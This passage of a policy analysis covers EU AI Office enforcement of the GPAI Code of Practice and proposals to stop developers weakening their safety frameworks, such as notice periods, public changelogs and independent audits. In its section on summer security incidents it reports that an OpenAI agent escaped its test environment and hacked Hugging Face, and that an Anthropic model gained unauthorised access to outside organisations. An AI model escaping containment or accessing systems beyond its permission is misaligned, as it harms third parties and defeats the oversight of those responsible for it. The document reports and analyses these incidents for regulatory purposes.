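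The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's article gives 29 August, which cannot be right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but did not name them. She said others had not because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

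The safety questions concerned:

- how developers protect their models and infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

All four safety subjects have counterparts in the Code, and the first relates to the dispute over Anthropic's insider-theft promise of May 2025. But the questions concern what companies do. Public accounts of the requests don't mention risk tiers, rules on whether to proceed, or changes to a framework. A company that had weakened its framework's text without yet changing its conduct could answer every question comfortably.

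It is unclear how much pressure these first letters put on providers. They were titled "Simple request for information", and Euractiv reported that companies are legally obliged to answer, but that the Commission would have to send a second request before it could fine a company for not answering. Article 101 does not mention a second request, so this requirement presumably comes from more detailed procedural rules. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, described the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. He read the requests as a sign that the Office now expected providers to have their documents ready.

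#### The summer's security incidents

During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). He said the Commission was also building its own secure test environments. Until they are ready, an evaluation under Article 92 will depend heavily on the company's cooperation and outside experts.

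In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarised the Euronews article, said the AI Office had asked them for information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. These subjects match the August list, so the August and October reports may describe the same requests.

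Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Virkkunen maintained that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Article 55 favours the Commission's view because it includes risks that come from developing a model. But the Act's duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market, and a company might argue that they don't cover a model it has not released. If that narrower view prevailed, a developer could loosen its rules on internal use with little to fear from Article 55, regardless of the Code's terms.

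By 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies. The requests themselves did not establish any infringement, Arab 48 noted.

#### Guidance on frameworks

Virkkunen also said the Commission was advising companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this should take. The advice on timing is relevant to weakening because testing time is one of the easiest things to cut. A developer that shortened its tests after receiving such advice could hardly claim not to know what the Office expected.

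The Commission gave more detailed help on a different subject on 28 October, when it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). This report interprets Commitment 8 of the Code, on who manages systemic risk inside a company, and includes a detailed checklist. A Code Framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works.

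The AI Office could compare a new version of a framework with the checklist. For example, if a signatory moved the power to approve framework changes from its board to its chief executive and dissolved the team that checked whether staff followed the framework, the Office could ask who now provides assurance. The report's recommendations do not bind companies, but they make it harder to argue that the Code is vague.

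The Code itself is also due for its first two-yearly review by the summer of 2027.

#### OpenAI's planned rewrite

Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack. Because the attack was a security failure, the announcement suggests that OpenAI meant to tighten them. But the revision could add rules on containing agents during tests while loosening others. Anthropic's October 2024 revision also added some rules and loosened others. Comparing OpenAI's new rules with its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 will show whether it has kept its halt on developing Critical models and the competitor clause.

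EU law was relevant whether or not OpenAI had it in mind. Under the Code, a serious incident can oblige a signatory to reassess its Code Framework early, and a model breaking out of a test and attacking another company is a strong example of such an incident. But the Code did not require OpenAI to change its voluntary framework, and it would not prevent OpenAI from loosening it.

### Proposals for a real ratchet

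Gallagher, who criticised Anthropic's thin compliance document, finds three gaps in the European and American rules: minimum standards are rare and weak, nobody independent verifies that companies follow their frameworks, and nothing stops companies from weakening commitments that become inconvenient. She does not draft a rule to fill the third gap, but existing laws and company policies contain most of the provisions such a rule would need.

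**Prior notice** would be the smallest change. A signatory would have to notify the AI Office of any loosening of its framework some weeks before it took effect, perhaps 30 days. In May 2025 this would have given outsiders or a regulator time to question Anthropic's insider-theft change before the launch of Claude Opus 4. Companies would need to be free to tighten their rules immediately, so that they could fix a newly discovered danger without waiting a month. But the company would then make the first decision about which changes counted as loosening. A simple answer is to keep the old promise in force during the notice period unless the company has replaced it with something plainly stricter.

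**Public changelogs** already exist in part. California requires companies to publish a justification for material changes, and the Code requires a changelog for every change but lets the company share it only with the AI Office. Publishing the Code's changelogs, with redactions for security, would combine the EU rule's wider coverage with the openness of California's. It would also help readers find changes that a company left out, such as the competitor clause missing from Anthropic's 2024 change log, because they could compare the log with the framework itself.

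#### A non-regression rule

A rule against any weakening of a framework would also stop a company from dropping a test that no longer works, and would give it a reason to promise little in the first place. A more workable rule would let a company replace a commitment if it could show that the replacement protects at least as well. The Code already treats its standard security measures this way, and in 2026 Anthropic made a similar promise about some of its protections.

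In the example, the rule would let test results settle the dispute. Suppose the company had given its last five models both the uplift trial and the written quiz. If the quiz had flagged every model that the trial flagged, the company could make its case in a few pages. If the quiz had missed two of them, the company would have to keep the trial. A company without such data would have to collect it before making the change, which is roughly what a careful company would do anyway.

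The rule would work less well for risk tiers and for decisions on whether to proceed, where no experiment can show that a 60% threshold is as safe as a 50% one. Applying it would also require deciding whether to compare versions line by line or as a whole. A line-by-line comparison would never let a company trade an old safeguard for two better ones of a different kind, while comparing whole versions would require someone to weigh a new cyber threshold against fewer biology tests.

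The Code is not meant to create new duties, so a general non-regression rule would probably need an amendment to the Act. Binding commitments under Article 93 could achieve the same result, but only for one company and one risk at a time.

#### Independent standards and audits

Gallagher focuses more on who writes the standards. Her model is American accounting, where the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a non-profit body of specialists, writes the rules and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees the board. Companies cannot rewrite the standards their auditors apply. If an outside body set the minimum tests for biological risk, a developer could still loosen its own framework, but it would gain nothing by going below that minimum.

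She also cites a proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A government would define the outcomes it wants, then license and oversee competing private bodies that work out the technical methods. This system might adapt faster than a single standard-setter, but developers would have an obvious reason to choose the least demanding body. The licensing authority would then have to prevent a race to the bottom among these bodies instead of among AI companies.

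Outside audits would be most useful combined with the other rules. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its current framework will miss a loosening, because the company will have followed the new version. An auditor could instead check the company's reasons for each change against its internal data, which outsiders could not do for any of the 2024 and 2025 revisions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is starting to build the means for independent verification.

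#### Dean Ball's reply

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, has defended California's decision not to prescribe what a framework must contain. According to Gallagher, he argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead rather than technocrats. Gallagher accepts that policymakers should probably not write the technical standards, but she argues that the companies subject to them should not either, and that a specialist body could.

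Ball's argument counts against standards in general, including those set by a specialist body. Anthropic's quick biology tests stopped being informative within about two years, so a body that had made them compulsory in 2024 would have been enforcing a poor test by 2026. Such a body would also need staff, and many of the people with enough expertise work for the developers.

The argument is much weaker against notice periods and public changelogs, since a government can require a month's warning without knowing which biology test is best. A non-regression rule is an intermediate case, because the company would choose its own tests but a regulator would have to judge whether a new test was as good as the old one. That judgment takes some of the technical knowledge that Ball doubts governments have.

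On 20 March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place. If Congress overrode those laws, California's duty to publish and justify material changes to a framework could disappear. The AI Office would still receive every revision of a Code Framework, but neither EU nor US law would then require developers to tell the public why they had changed one.
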